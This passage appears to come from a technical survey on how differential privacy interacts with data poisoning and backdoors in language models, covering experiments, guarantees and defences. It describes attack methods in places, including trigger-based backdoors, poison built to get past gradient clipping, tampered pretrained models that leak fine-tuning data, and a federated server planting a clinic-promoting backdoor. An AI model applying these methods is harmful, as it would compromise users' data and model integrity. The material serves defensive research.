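Differentially private training must still allow a model to learn patterns that many records share. Thousands of sentences that contain "cf" and have the same label form such a pattern, and the training algorithm treats them much as it would thousands of favourable reviews that contain "masterpiece". Waheed and colleagues describe 67 poisoned records as a few outliers that clipping and noise can suppress, and 3,367 as a subpopulation whose gradients share a direction.

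A rough calculation shows how this works. Each poisoned gradient has one part from the trigger and another from the rest of the sentence. The trigger parts point the same way and add up, while the other parts largely cancel. Suppose the clipping length is 1 and a tenth of each clipped gradient lies in the trigger direction. Suppose training takes 1,000 steps with batches of about 1,000 sentences and a noise multiplier of 2, which corresponds to an ε of roughly 1. These settings are invented because Waheed and colleagues do not report their batch size, clipping length or δ.

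| Poisoned sentences | Average number in each batch | Total push in the trigger direction | Typical total noise in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 9 | 63 |
| 67 | 1 | 100 | 63 |
| 673 | 10 | 1,000 | 63 |
| 3,367 | 50 | 5,000 | 63 |

The push adds up over the steps, while most of the noise cancels. The push is not much larger than the noise with 67 sentences, but it is about 80 times larger with 3,367.

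Clipping probably explains better than noise why 67 poisoned sentences fail. If noise were the main reason, moving from ε = 1 to ε = 8 should have helped the attacker considerably, because it makes the noise several times smaller, but attack success rose only from 2.0% to 3.6%. The model has to move a certain distance in the trigger direction before "cf" can change its answer. In ordinary training, a sentence that the model gets wrong can produce a large gradient, so a few poisoned sentences can cover that distance quickly. Clipping limits how far each appearance of a poisoned sentence moves the model. Even without noise, 67 sentences may therefore never move it far enough, whereas 3,367 sentences can move it 50 times as far.

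This explanation would agree with Hong and colleagues and with Oprea and Jagielski, who also credit clipping. Waheed and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with clipping and no noise, which would be needed to confirm it.

### What the guarantee covers and what the experiment measured

With 67 poisoned records and ε = 1, group privacy allows the attack's success rate to grow by a factor of up to e⁶⁷, or about 10²⁹, but the measured success rate was 2%.

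DP-SGD stopped the attack with many more poisoned records than its guarantee covers. Suppose a model trained privately on clean data would mistakenly give the attacker's preferred label to 2% of the triggered sentences. Ignoring δ, three poisoned records could raise this rate to at most 40% at ε = 1, but four could raise it to 100%. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows a rate of 100% with just one poisoned record. In the experiments, DP-SGD stopped the attack with 67 poisoned records at both settings.

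These results are compatible, because a bound above 100% is consistent with any result. They differ so much because the guarantee covers every private training method and every possible attack, including a method that reacts to each poisoned record as strongly as ε permits and an attacker who can exploit that. Waheed and colleagues tested one training method against an attack designed for models without privacy.

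The measured protection is useful evidence about simple attacks, but it does not prove that a model will resist stronger ones. A developer who relies on it assumes that real attackers won't find a much more effective method than inserting "cf" into random sentences.

### An attacker who knows about the clipping

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) describes poison designed to work despite clipping. To measure how much privacy DP-SGD really provides, the researchers trained 500 models on clean data and 500 on data with k poisoned records, and looked for a test to tell the two groups apart. They then repeated the test on newly trained models. If the test flags 90% of poisoned models and 30% of clean ones, for example, the poison has tripled the probability that a model is flagged. With one poisoned record, ε must then be at least log 3, or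 about 1.1, before allowing for statistical error.

An ordinary backdoor was almost useless for demonstrating privacy loss. When training on pictures of T-shirts and trousers used clipping but no noise, the backdoor could demonstrate an ε of at most 0.11, although the true ε without noise is infinite. Ordinary backdoors rely on long gradients, which clipping shortens.

The new attack places a poisoned example along the direction in which the clean data vary least. It gives the example the label that the model considers least likely and adds up to eight identical copies. The clean data hardly move the model in that direction, so even small gradients from the poisoned examples have a clear effect.

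This closed part of the gap. For small networks that always started from the same initial parameters, the attack demonstrated an ε of 0.15 when the proved value was 1, and 1.9 when it was 8, leaving a gap of a factor of four to eight. Random initial parameters hid the trace better and made the gap much larger. A model fine-tuned from a public version starts mostly from known parameters, so it would have less of this extra protection.

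Jagielski and colleagues also found that the measured leakage depended more on the clipping length than on the amount of noise. *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) tried another poisoning attack on DP-SGD and got results about as good as those of the clipping-aware attack.

Detecting poison is easier than controlling a model, though, because the test only has to find a small statistical difference, while a backdoor has to change the model's answer to most inputs with the trigger. The attack by Jagielski and colleagues therefore shows that poison can get past clipping, but it does not show that 67 records designed to do so would plant a working backdoor in Llama.

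A better attack might succeed with fewer records than the experiment suggests. Waheed and colleagues put the trigger into varied sentences, so much of each clipped gradient probably concerned the rest of the sentence. An attacker could write very short or nearly identical sentences whose gradients mostly concern the trigger. In the rough calculation above, raising the trigger's share of each gradient from a tenth to the whole would give 67 sentences the same push as 670. The strong attack that defeated clipping in Hong and colleagues' tests also used many identical examples. A developer could remove near-duplicates before training, which would force the attacker to vary the text again.

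Ma and colleagues found that attacks generally worked better when they took the privacy noise into account. But nobody appears to have tested a backdoor designed for DP-SGD on a large language model.

Measuring the true privacy loss more precisely would not make the guarantee useful for 67 records. In the same audit, the highest ε that Jagielski and colleagues could demonstrate on the clothing pictures was 0.17, where the proved value was 1. Even if 0.17 were the true loss for Llama, the factor for 67 records would still be about 90,000. A useful certificate for that many records would need a proof about how DP-SGD learns as well as how private it is.

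### Runs that would include model size

The Llama experiment comes closest to testing scale, privacy and poisoning together, but it used only one model size, so it cannot show whether larger models are easier or harder to protect. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, but they trained without differential privacy. In the Llama experiment, the dataset size was fixed, so poison count and poison rate rose together and their effects cannot be separated.

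The task was also much simpler than most uses of a language model. Making a model choose the wrong one of two labels may take less poison than teaching it to run a malicious command, and DP-SGD may affect the two attacks differently. The trigger was always the same string. Meta had pretrained Llama without differential privacy, so the guarantee covered only the film reviews used for fine-tuning and does not extend to a backdoor that entered the model during pretraining.

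No published study appears to vary model size, ε and poison count together. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) compares several model sizes and fine-tuning methods, but it tests attempts to extract private data, not poisoning. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) finds that a backdoor survives when participants add noise to their updates, but the server plants that backdoor, and the noise is too weak to be a practical privacy defence.

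Fine-tuning could fill much of this gap at moderate cost. A suitable set of runs would combine:

- models of about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from the same family
- ordinary training, clipping without noise, ε = 8 and ε = 1
- 0, 67, 250, 673 and 3,367 poisoned records
- two datasets, one ten times as large as the other

Five random seeds for each combination makes 600 runs. The runs without poison would show how often each model makes the mistake the attacker wants anyway. Runs with clipping but no noise would help separate the effects of these two parts of DP-SGD, and using two dataset sizes would help separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their proportion. Researchers would also have to tune the batch size and learning rate for every model size and privacy level, because a private model that has barely learned its task will not have learned the backdoor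 either. They should repeat at least some of the runs with poison designed to get past clipping.

Adapters complicate the question of scale, because an 8-billion-parameter model with small adapters may have fewer trainable parameters than a 1-billion-parameter model with large ones. The runs would need to vary adapter size separately from model size, or train all the parameters in some of the models. Testing VaultGemma's setting would require private pretraining on poisoned text, which takes far more compute. A first test could use models with tens of millions of parameters, as McKenna and colleagues did for their scaling laws.

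## Experiments in which poisoning and data leaks enable each other

In the experiments so far, attackers poisoned data to change a model's behaviour. Poisoned records can also make a model reveal more about other people's records, and information that leaks during training can help an attacker build a better backdoor.

### How poison exposes an honest record

A model leaks a record's presence in its training data if it would behave differently without that record. Most records have little effect on their own because the data contains many similar ones. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can increase a target record's effect by adding records that contradict it. The added records pull the model towards a wrong answer and the target pulls it back, so the model's answer shows whether the target was in the training data.

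The clearest case is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an input by a vote among the closest training examples. If an attacker adds poisoned examples so that the target's own record decides the vote, one query reveals whether that record was in the training data. Adding correctly labeled copies of the target would not help the attacker, because the model would then give the correct label whether or not the original record was present.

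Tramèr and colleagues tested whether poisoning makes membership inference more effective, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a given picture was in the training data. Without poisoning, the attack identified 7% of the pictures that were in the training data while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of those that weren't. With eight poisoned records per target, about 0.03% of the training data, it identified 59% at the same false positive rate.

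One picture of a ship shows why. Without poison, the models were at least 99.98% confident in the right label whether or not they had trained on the picture. With 16 poisoned records, their confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if they had trained on the picture and at most 2.4% if they had not.

Poisoning reduced the protection of ordinary records the most. Among the 5% of pictures that were hardest to recognise, four poisoned records raised the attack's success rate from 0.1% to 43%. Among the easiest 5%, the attack already recognised 73% without poison. People whose data resemble everyone else's therefore cannot rely on that resemblance to protect them.

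Limiting each example's influence helped in some cases. Tramèr and colleagues capped the loss on each example, which has a similar effect to clipping gradients. With a moderate cap, adding more than one poisoned record per target made the attack less effective. But the same cap did nothing against an attacker who supplied half the training data and wanted to expose everyone else's. Similarly, clipping stopped backdoor attacks that used a few poisoned records, but not those that used thousands.

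Poison can also make membership tests give wrong answers. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) poisoned language models' training data and pushed the accuracy of existing tests well below random guessing. A test result is therefore weak evidence about what a model was trained on if someone may have tampered with the data.

### Secrets in language models

Tramèr and colleagues also hid random six-digit numbers in the training text of small GPT-2 models. With 64 poisoned passages, the median number of guesses needed to find a number fell from 9,018 to 230. The attacker also had to control the text just before the number to get this result. Without that control, poisoning cut the average guesswork by a factor of only about 3.5.

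Two studies from 2026 tested larger models. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) assumed an attacker who knows the form of a record, such as a sentence ending in a Social Security number, but not the number itself. The study targeted 100 secrets, with 100 poisoned records for each, and counted a secret as leaked if the model gave it a probability above 50%. Without poisoning, no model leaked more than 1% of the secrets. Poisoning raised the share to 54% in a model with 82 million parameters and 76% in one with 355 million. Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters leaked 98% to 100%, but the study trained them on different data and with adapters, so the jump may not come from size. Their rates are also too close to 100% to show a trend among them.

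Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied a weaker attacker, who contributes examples to a fine-tuning dataset without knowing the other contributors' questions and later sees only the model's text output. They mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 honest ones. The table shows the percentage of honest questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word.

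| Model | Maths: no poison | Maths: poison | Maths and coding: no poison | Maths and coding: poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 1.8 | 6.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 2.4 | 8.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| Mistral Nemo (12 billion) | 1.9 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 |

The larger Qwen model leaked more than the smaller one in every column. But on the maths data, poison multiplied the leak by about 3.5 in both, so the larger model seems to memorise more in general without being more sensitive to poison. Earlier work on unpoisoned models also found that larger models memorise more of their training data, according to the survey *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023). Size predicts little between model families, since Llama leaked the least of the four poisoned models on one dataset and the most on the other.

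Fifty poisoned examples worked about as well as 100 on the larger Qwen model with the maths data, recovering 8.8% of the questions. The leak also stayed at a similar level when Furukawa and Oprea kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and changed the size of the fine-tuning dataset. Souly and colleagues found the same for backdoors, so adding clean data may be a poor defence against both kinds of attack. The best filter Furukawa and Oprea tried caught only 39% of the poisoned examples. They did not test differential privacy.

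### Pretrained models that leak later data

Most developers fine-tune a model that someone else trained, so an attacker can tamper with the model without touching the private data. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) altered a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters to make it easier to tell, after fine-tuning, whether certain personal records had been in the fine-tuning data. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, membership inference recognised 87.4% of the records that were in the data, compared with 4.9% for an unaltered model. The two models had the same loss on ordinary text, so a developer would have had no obvious reason to suspect tampering.

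The attack also exposed records the attacker had not targeted, at a rate of about 66%. Fine-tuning small adapters instead of all the parameters lowered the rate for targeted records to 32.6%. Wen and colleagues tested models with up to 2.7 billion parameters and found that larger ones leaked more on average, though a model with 350 million parameters was an exception.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, recovered whole training examples. They altered parts of a network so that each would react to a single fine-tuning example, store it in the model's parameters and then switch off, which kept later training from overwriting it. They extracted recognisable photographs from an image model and nearly complete questions from BERT. Their experiments used small datasets, and the alterations made the models somewhat less accurate.

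### Why differential privacy still protects an honest record

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change the trained model, whatever the other records contain. The limit stays the same even if an attacker fills the rest of the data with the records most harmful to that person, however many poisoned records there are. Tramèr and colleagues make this point, but they did not train a model with differential privacy.

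At ε = 2, group privacy puts no useful limit on a backdoor planted with 250 records. But whatever those records contain, Anna's record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of 7.4, plus δ.

The guarantee also limits membership inference. The table shows the largest share of training records that any attack could recognise if it wrongly flagged one in a thousand records that were not in the training data. The figures omit δ.

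| ε | Largest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

Any ε below about 6.4 would therefore have ruled out the 59% that Tramèr and colleagues reached by poisoning. An ε of 2 would also have protected the six-digit numbers. If a number appears in only one protected record, an attacker with 230 guesses would find it at most 0.17% of the time.

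The DP-SGD guarantee also holds when someone has tampered with the pretrained model, because the proof applies to any starting parameters. But tampering can bring the real leakage close to the proved limit. Ponomareva and colleagues defended values of ε up to 10 partly because most attackers see only the finished model and so probably learn less than the limit allows. Feng and Tramèr built a pretrained model for which the measured leakage to such an attacker was close to the limit. They conclude that values of ε above 8 are unsafe when the developer doesn't trust the source of the pretrained model.

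Al Mamun and colleagues' data do not support their further claim that their attack gets around differential privacy. They trained GPT-2 Small with several levels of noise and ranked candidate numbers by how sharply the model preferred each one to similar numbers. The true number came first only at noise levels so low that ε was infinite. At ε = 10, it was in the top 100 but not the top 50, and it scored below the average wrong candidate, so the ranking gave the attacker no useful information. They also tested only one secret. The experiment does show that privacy worsened the model's performance, since the loss was 4.81 at ε = 10, compared with 0.71 when there was almost no noise.

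Repeated information is a more serious gap. Wen and colleagues put each private record into the fine-tuning data ten times. If every copy counts as a separate record, a guarantee of ε = 1 allows the ten copies together to change a probability by a factor of up to about 22,000. Repetition is probably also why VaultGemma completed a random-looking hash. An attacker can exploit repetition without poisoning the data, but a developer who wants to protect people from poisoners has to choose a privacy unit that covers every copy of a person's information.

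### Measuring ε with inserted records

The guarantee also fails if the software has a bug, such as adding too little noise or clipping the gradient of a whole batch instead of each example's. The trained model may still look normal, but developers can look for such bugs with the kind of audit that Jagielski and colleagues introduced. The audit inserts poisoned examples to measure a lower bound on ε, which developers can compare with the proved upper bound.

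Earlier audits measured privacy leakage close to the proved ε only when the tester could see the model's parameters and insert arbitrary gradients. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) came close using only the finished model's outputs, by choosing starting parameters that made the inserted record as easy to detect as possible.

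| Training data | Proved ε | Measured ε, 1,000 records | Measured ε, full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 7.21 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 6.95 | 4.96 |

Even the lowest of these values, 4.96, means that one record changed some probability by a factor of more than 140. The proof allows a factor of about 22,000. The gap could mean that the proven bound is looser than necessary or that a better test exists. Models with ordinary starting parameters may leak less.

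Audits need many training runs to demonstrate a large ε. Suppose a test flags all 500 models trained with the inserted record and none of 500 trained without it. The true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.6%, so the audit can show only that ε is at least about 5. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) presents a method that needs fewer training runs because it accounts for how the privacy mechanism works, and recommends that developers include audits in their routine software tests.

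If the measured lower bound on ε is higher than the proved ε, and chance can't explain the difference, the software or the proof is wrong. A low measurement does not show that the software is correct, because a weak test also gives a low one.

### From leaked updates to a backdoor

In federated training, participants train on their own data and send only model updates to a server. A malicious participant can exploit this to learn other people's secrets. When Al Mamun and colleagues made one of ten participants malicious, the shared model gave 83% to 100% of the targeted secrets a probability above 50%. Boudou and colleagues constructed an attack that uses membership inference to decide when to start manipulating the model.

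*When the Aggregator Cheats* describes an attack in which the server uses leaked information to plant a backdoor in a medical chatbot. The chatbot is meant to recommend a particular clinic whenever a question contains a trigger phrase, and to answer normally otherwise. The server recovers some of the participants' words from their updates, uses another language model to turn them into realistic questions and answers, and fine-tunes the finished chatbot on these. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 10, and the chatbot scored 7.69 without a backdoor.

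| Source of the server's training text | Backdoor success | Quality of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
| Public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| Participants' real data | 95% | 7.47 |
| Rebuilt from participants' updates | 95% | 7.41 |

The server could plant a backdoor without leaked text, but the chatbot's ordinary answers then became noticeably worse. When the server used text rebuilt from the updates, the quality of those answers barely changed, which makes the backdoor much harder to notice.

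The researchers then had participants clip their updates and add noise, as in differential privacy. The backdoor still worked in 95% to 100% of cases. However, the noise gave no meaningful formal guarantee, and the paper describes it as too light to be a practical defence. The noise multiplier was 0.0001, compared with 0.61 for VaultGemma. The paper doesn't give ε, but the standard formula puts it at 50 million or more for a single update.

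Even this much noise lowered the chatbot's score from 7.69 to 3.69 before any poisoning. Model scale and the small number of participants explain much of the drop. Across 8 billion parameters, the noise in one update is about nine times as long as the clipping limit, and averaging over four participants only halves it. VaultGemma's much stronger noise was tolerable because Google averaged about 518,000 sequences at every step.

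A real privacy guarantee would not have stopped this server from planting a backdoor, because the server fine-tunes the model after the participants have finished. Stronger noise could at most keep the server from getting the realistic text that hides the backdoor. Encryption that showed the server only the total of all updates did not prevent the attack, since a total over four or six participants still reveals a lot about their data. Further training by the participants worked better, and 100 small training steps on a participant's own clean data cut the backdoor's success rate from 95% to 8%.

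## How training method, architecture and data shift the trade-off

Besides a model's size and its ε, developers choose whether to start from someone else's model, how many models to train, what to penalise during training and whose text to accept. Some of these choices improve two of the three properties at once, though often by leaving part of the data unprotected.

### Starting from a public model

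The most effective choice so far is to pretrain on public data without privacy and then fine-tune on sensitive data with DP-SGD. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) reports that the best private ImageNet model trained from scratch reached 39.4% accuracy at ε = 8, while a model pretrained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

Two papers from October 2021 established this approach for language models. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2021) found that larger models suited private training better at ε of about 7. Researchers had expected small models to do best, because the noise grows with √d. The MNLI score is the percentage of cases in which the model correctly judges whether one sentence follows from another. On DART, the model turns table entries into sentences, and the BLEU score measures their overlap with human-written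 text.

| Model and test | Without privacy | With privacy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base, MNLI | 87.6 | 83.5 | 4.1 |
| RoBERTa-Large, MNLI | 90.2 | 87.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium, DART | 47.1 | 42.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-2 Large, DART | 47.5 | 43.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, DART | 48.1 | 43.8 | 4.3 |

In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021), Li, Tramèr and colleagues also found that larger models did better, and they investigated why. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters to describe restaurants from tables of facts. At ε = 8, its BLEU score was 63.2, compared with 69.5 without privacy. The same network trained privately from random parameters scored only 24.2, so most of the ability came from pretraining.

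The number of parameters that received noise did not predict the score. Training low-rank adapters with about 150,000 parameters gave a score of 63.4, about the same as training all 125 million parameters. Prefix tuning, which trains about 10 million parameters that act as an artificial prompt, scored 49.3. This fits the later finding by Li and colleagues that about 100 directions held nearly all the useful gradient information in a fine-tuning task.

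Making the private task resemble pretraining also helped. RoBERTa is pretrained to fill in missing words, so Li and colleagues had it classify film reviews by completing the sentence "It is ..." with a word such as "awesome" or "terrible". At ε = 3, this raised RoBERTa-Base's accuracy from 86.1% to 91.9%.

Larger models may lose less performance to privacy noise because pretraining leaves them less to learn. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that larger pretrained models can learn a task by changing their parameters along fewer directions, but did not test this with privacy noise. They also warn that their models might still be too small to show the drawbacks of size.

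Later results are mixed. *DP-SelFT* (2026), which trains only selected layers, reports MNLI accuracies of 59.8%, 72.0% and 79.7% for three RoBERTa models of increasing size at ε = 5. These are well below the 2021 scores, so the setups must differ, but larger models scored higher in both. *SynBench* (2025) used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write private synthetic text and found no consistent benefit from size. On one dataset, the smallest model produced the most useful text at every ε up to 4. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) found that private fine-tuning made Llama 2 noticeably worse even at ε = 10 and took 7 to 31 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

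Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini argue that standard tests exaggerate the benefit of public pretraining because the "private" data are so similar to the public data. For example, every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet. OpenAI's CLIP gets 96.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any training on it, which amounts to ε = 0. But on PCam, a medical image dataset, another web-trained model was right only 59.6% of the time without fine-tuning, slightly better than guessing. They do cite later work in which private fine-tuning came close to non-private results on chest X-rays.

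### What low-rank adapters change

Yu and colleagues give a geometric reason why low-rank adapters could help private training. Noise added to the adapter can move the model only in the directions the adapter allows. Training every parameter adds noise in all directions, which may erase what the model learned in pretraining when there is little private data.

The measurements only partly support this. In *SynBench*, adapters beat full fine-tuning at every ε on two datasets that the models showed no sign of having seen, but full fine-tuning mostly did better on two others that seemed to have leaked into pretraining. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) found that an even smaller adapter, with 65,600 parameters, predicted text better than ordinary low-rank adapters at every privacy level. Adapters also need different settings in private training. Ramesh and colleagues multiplied the scale of the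 adapter's contribution by 16 in their private runs instead of using a large learning rate.

The formal guarantee is the same for an adapter as for the whole model, but measured leakage can differ. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Pythia model at ε = 8 and tried to identify which records the model had trained on. The table shows the probability that their strongest attack ranked a training record above a non-training record, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

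| Parameters trained | Data unlike the pretraining data | Data like the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapter | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Prefix | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Last layer | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| All | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that private data leak more when they resemble the pretraining data. The averages support this (0.78 versus 0.73), but the last-layer results show the opposite.

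Leakage from the private model cannot fully explain these scores. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee limits the score to about 0.525 if both groups of records come from the same pool, yet full fine-tuning scored 0.75 on familiar data. The attack's comparison model, which Marek and colleagues trained on another part of the same dataset, may be part of the reason. When they used the original Pythia for comparison instead, the average scores at ε = 8 were only 0.51 and 0.55.

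Nobody appears to have tested whether adapters make a model harder to poison. Waheed and colleagues used adapters in every run of their Llama backdoor experiment, so they had no runs without adapters for comparison.

### What private fine-tuning leaves unprotected

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini's main objection, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues also raised, is that the guarantee does not cover the pretraining data. Tramèr and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as private. A user called Peter W. then types "The phone number of Peter W. is:", and the model completes it correctly. The company is imaginary, but GPT-2 did memorize this man's number from a document on the web. The fine-tuning guarantee still holds, but Peter W. would be unlikely to agree that the model is private.

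People often do not know that their data are public. GPT-2, for example, trained on a log of a private chat that someone had posted without the participants' knowledge. Pretraining on carefully selected or volunteered text would avoid this problem, but much of the benefit of pretraining currently comes from huge, uncurated datasets. The best public models are also too large to run on people's own devices, so users have to send private data to a company's server.

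The guarantee likewise doesn't cover poison in the pretraining data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) planted backdoors in models with up to 7 billion parameters. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), poison in 0.1% of the pretraining data still affected the models after instruction tuning and training on human preferences. Souly and colleagues nearly removed a backdoor by fine-tuning, but they used examples that directly contradicted it. Private fine-tuning limits what the model learns from each example, so it may remove less of a backdoor than ordinary fine-tuning does, though no published experiment seems to have tested this.

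### Splitting the data and voting

Another approach keeps each poisoned record away from most of the training. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, analyse a method called Deep Partition Aggregation:

1. A fixed rule assigns each record to one of k shares, using only the record's content.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each share.
3. All k models vote on every new input, and the label with the most votes wins.

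Adding or removing one record affects one share, so it changes at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. An attacker who adds or removes m records therefore cannot change the answer if

m < gap / 2

Suppose 250 models vote on a picture, with 150 for "cat", 80 for "dog" and 20 for other labels. The gap is 70, so adding up to 34 records cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. Replacing a record counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so this certificate covers up to 17 replacements. It also covers inputs with a backdoor trigger. But each answer has its own certificate, and a vote of 126 to 124 is not safe against even one poisoned record.

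The same structure also makes privacy easier to achieve. Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) adds noise to the vote counts before releasing the winning label. One record can move one vote, which changes two counts by 1 each. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution (sharply peaked, with long tails) of scale b to each count gives ε = 2/b for that answer. With b = 20, ε is 0.1, and the noise puts "dog" ahead of "cat" in about 4% of runs. Ten poisoned records can shrink the gap between the two counts to 50, which raises that share to about 9%.

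Every answer from the vote adds to the privacy loss, so PATE uses the vote only to label a limited set of public examples. The developer trains a "student" model on those labels, and the student can answer any number of questions with no further privacy loss.

Scale is the main difficulty. Protecting against Souly and colleagues' 250 documents requires a gap of at least 501 votes, which takes 501 models even if they all agree. If those models split the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, each would get about 519 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters. The developer would also have to run all 501 models for every word of output. Votes on the next word often scatter over many reasonable options, which leaves a small gap.

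More data helps if the number of poisoned examples stays the same. With 20 trillion tokens, each of the 501 models would get about 40 billion, enough to train a model with 2 billion parameters.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Voting works best when each model can learn from a small share of the training data. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the amount of data needed to learn limits every defence. They propose that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict a given input accurately, no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones. Beyond that, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data could reduce the prediction to a random guess.

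Part of the argument resembles the two-story proof for averages. Suppose two possible worlds call for different answers but produce data that differ in only 1% of cases. A learner needs on the order of 100 clean examples to tell the worlds apart. An attacker can make 50,000 examples from one world look exactly like data from the other by changing about 500 of them, which is N/n with N = 50,000 and n = 100.

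Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three simplified problems. In one, each class follows a bell curve in many dimensions. In another, every input has an unrelated label, so a learner can only memorise, as with Feldman's owls. A learner needs about N examples to learn a fact that appears in one record out of N, so it can tolerate about one poisoned record.

If the conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defence, because a developer can split the data into about N/n shares of n examples each. The conjecture also implies that the defence can withstand more poisoning when models need fewer examples to learn. Wang and colleagues used stronger data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) so that each model needed less data. On CIFAR-10, the models reached the same accuracy with half as many images, and the number of poisoned records the defence was certified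 to withstand roughly doubled. On a set of traffic signs, that number more than tripled.

By this logic, pretraining should help too. If a pretrained model could learn to classify film reviews from 100 sentences, the 67,349 sentences in Waheed and colleagues' dataset could be split to train 673 separate models. If 80% of those models were right about a typical sentence, their vote on it would provably withstand about 200 poisoned sentences. In Waheed and colleagues' experiment, DP-SGD stopped an attack that used 67 poisoned sentences, but without a proof. The vote would be safe only if the pretrained model were clean, since all 673 models would inherit any backdoor it contained.

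*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture is about attacks on one chosen input. Ruining a model's answers in general may take much more poison, because the same poisoned records may not work against many different inputs.

### Bounding every possible update

A developer can also try to certify a single model. Certified gradient training tracks every set of parameters that an attacker could have caused at each training step. If all of these sets give the same answer to an input, no attack that stays within the assumed number of poisoned examples can change that answer.

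Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its gradient on an example x is θ − x. Each batch has 100 examples, one of them poisoned, and the step size is 0.1. Clipping keeps the poisoned gradient between −1 and 1, so after one step θ can be off by at most 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.001. At the next step, the attacker can add another 0.001, but the 99 clean gradients also move θ back, removing about a tenth of the earlier error. The total error stays below about 0.01 however long training lasts.

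An exact calculation like this is impossible for a neural network. The practical alternative is to compute a range for each quantity separately, ignoring how the quantities depend on each other. In the example, this leaves out the fact that a higher θ always produces a stronger pull back. The honest gradients then seem to add to the error instead of reducing it, and the range grows by about 10% per step. After 50 steps the bound is about 1.1, which is a hundred times too large.

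The ranges are even looser in networks with many layers. Published certificates of this kind appear to cover only small networks, and extending them to models with billions of parameters would require much tighter bounds. The method does not provide differential privacy, because its bounds apply to only one dataset and it adds no noise.

### Paying for resistance with a worse fit

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studies a defence that makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. The mathematics uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with every training example and behaves like an extremely wide neural network. Suppose an attacker adds m nearly identical poisoned examples to a dataset of n, and an input with the trigger looks almost the same to the model as those examples. The attack then achieves a fraction of its full effect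 equal to about

m / (nλ + m)

where λ is the strength of ordinary regularisation. With n = 50,000 and λ = 0.001, 5 poisoned examples achieve 9% of the effect, 50 achieve half and 500 achieve 91%.

This formula allows both patterns researchers have seen in poisoning experiments. If λ stays fixed as the dataset grows, the attacker needs to poison a fixed fraction of the data. If the developer lowers λ in proportion to 1/n, a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough.

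The defence penalises the squared gradient of the error with respect to the input. Granziol proves that in kernel regression, strengthening this penalty always makes the model fit its training data less closely. The table shows tests on a 110-layer image classifier with 2% poisoned data. An epoch is one pass over the data.

| Strength of penalty | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
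|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

At 90 epochs, the strongest penalty nearly stopped the attack, but accuracy was about six points lower than with the weakest penalty. Training for longer recovered four of those points but also brought back the backdoor. It still improved the trade-off slightly, since accuracy at an attack success rate of 82% rose from 80.9% to 82.3%.

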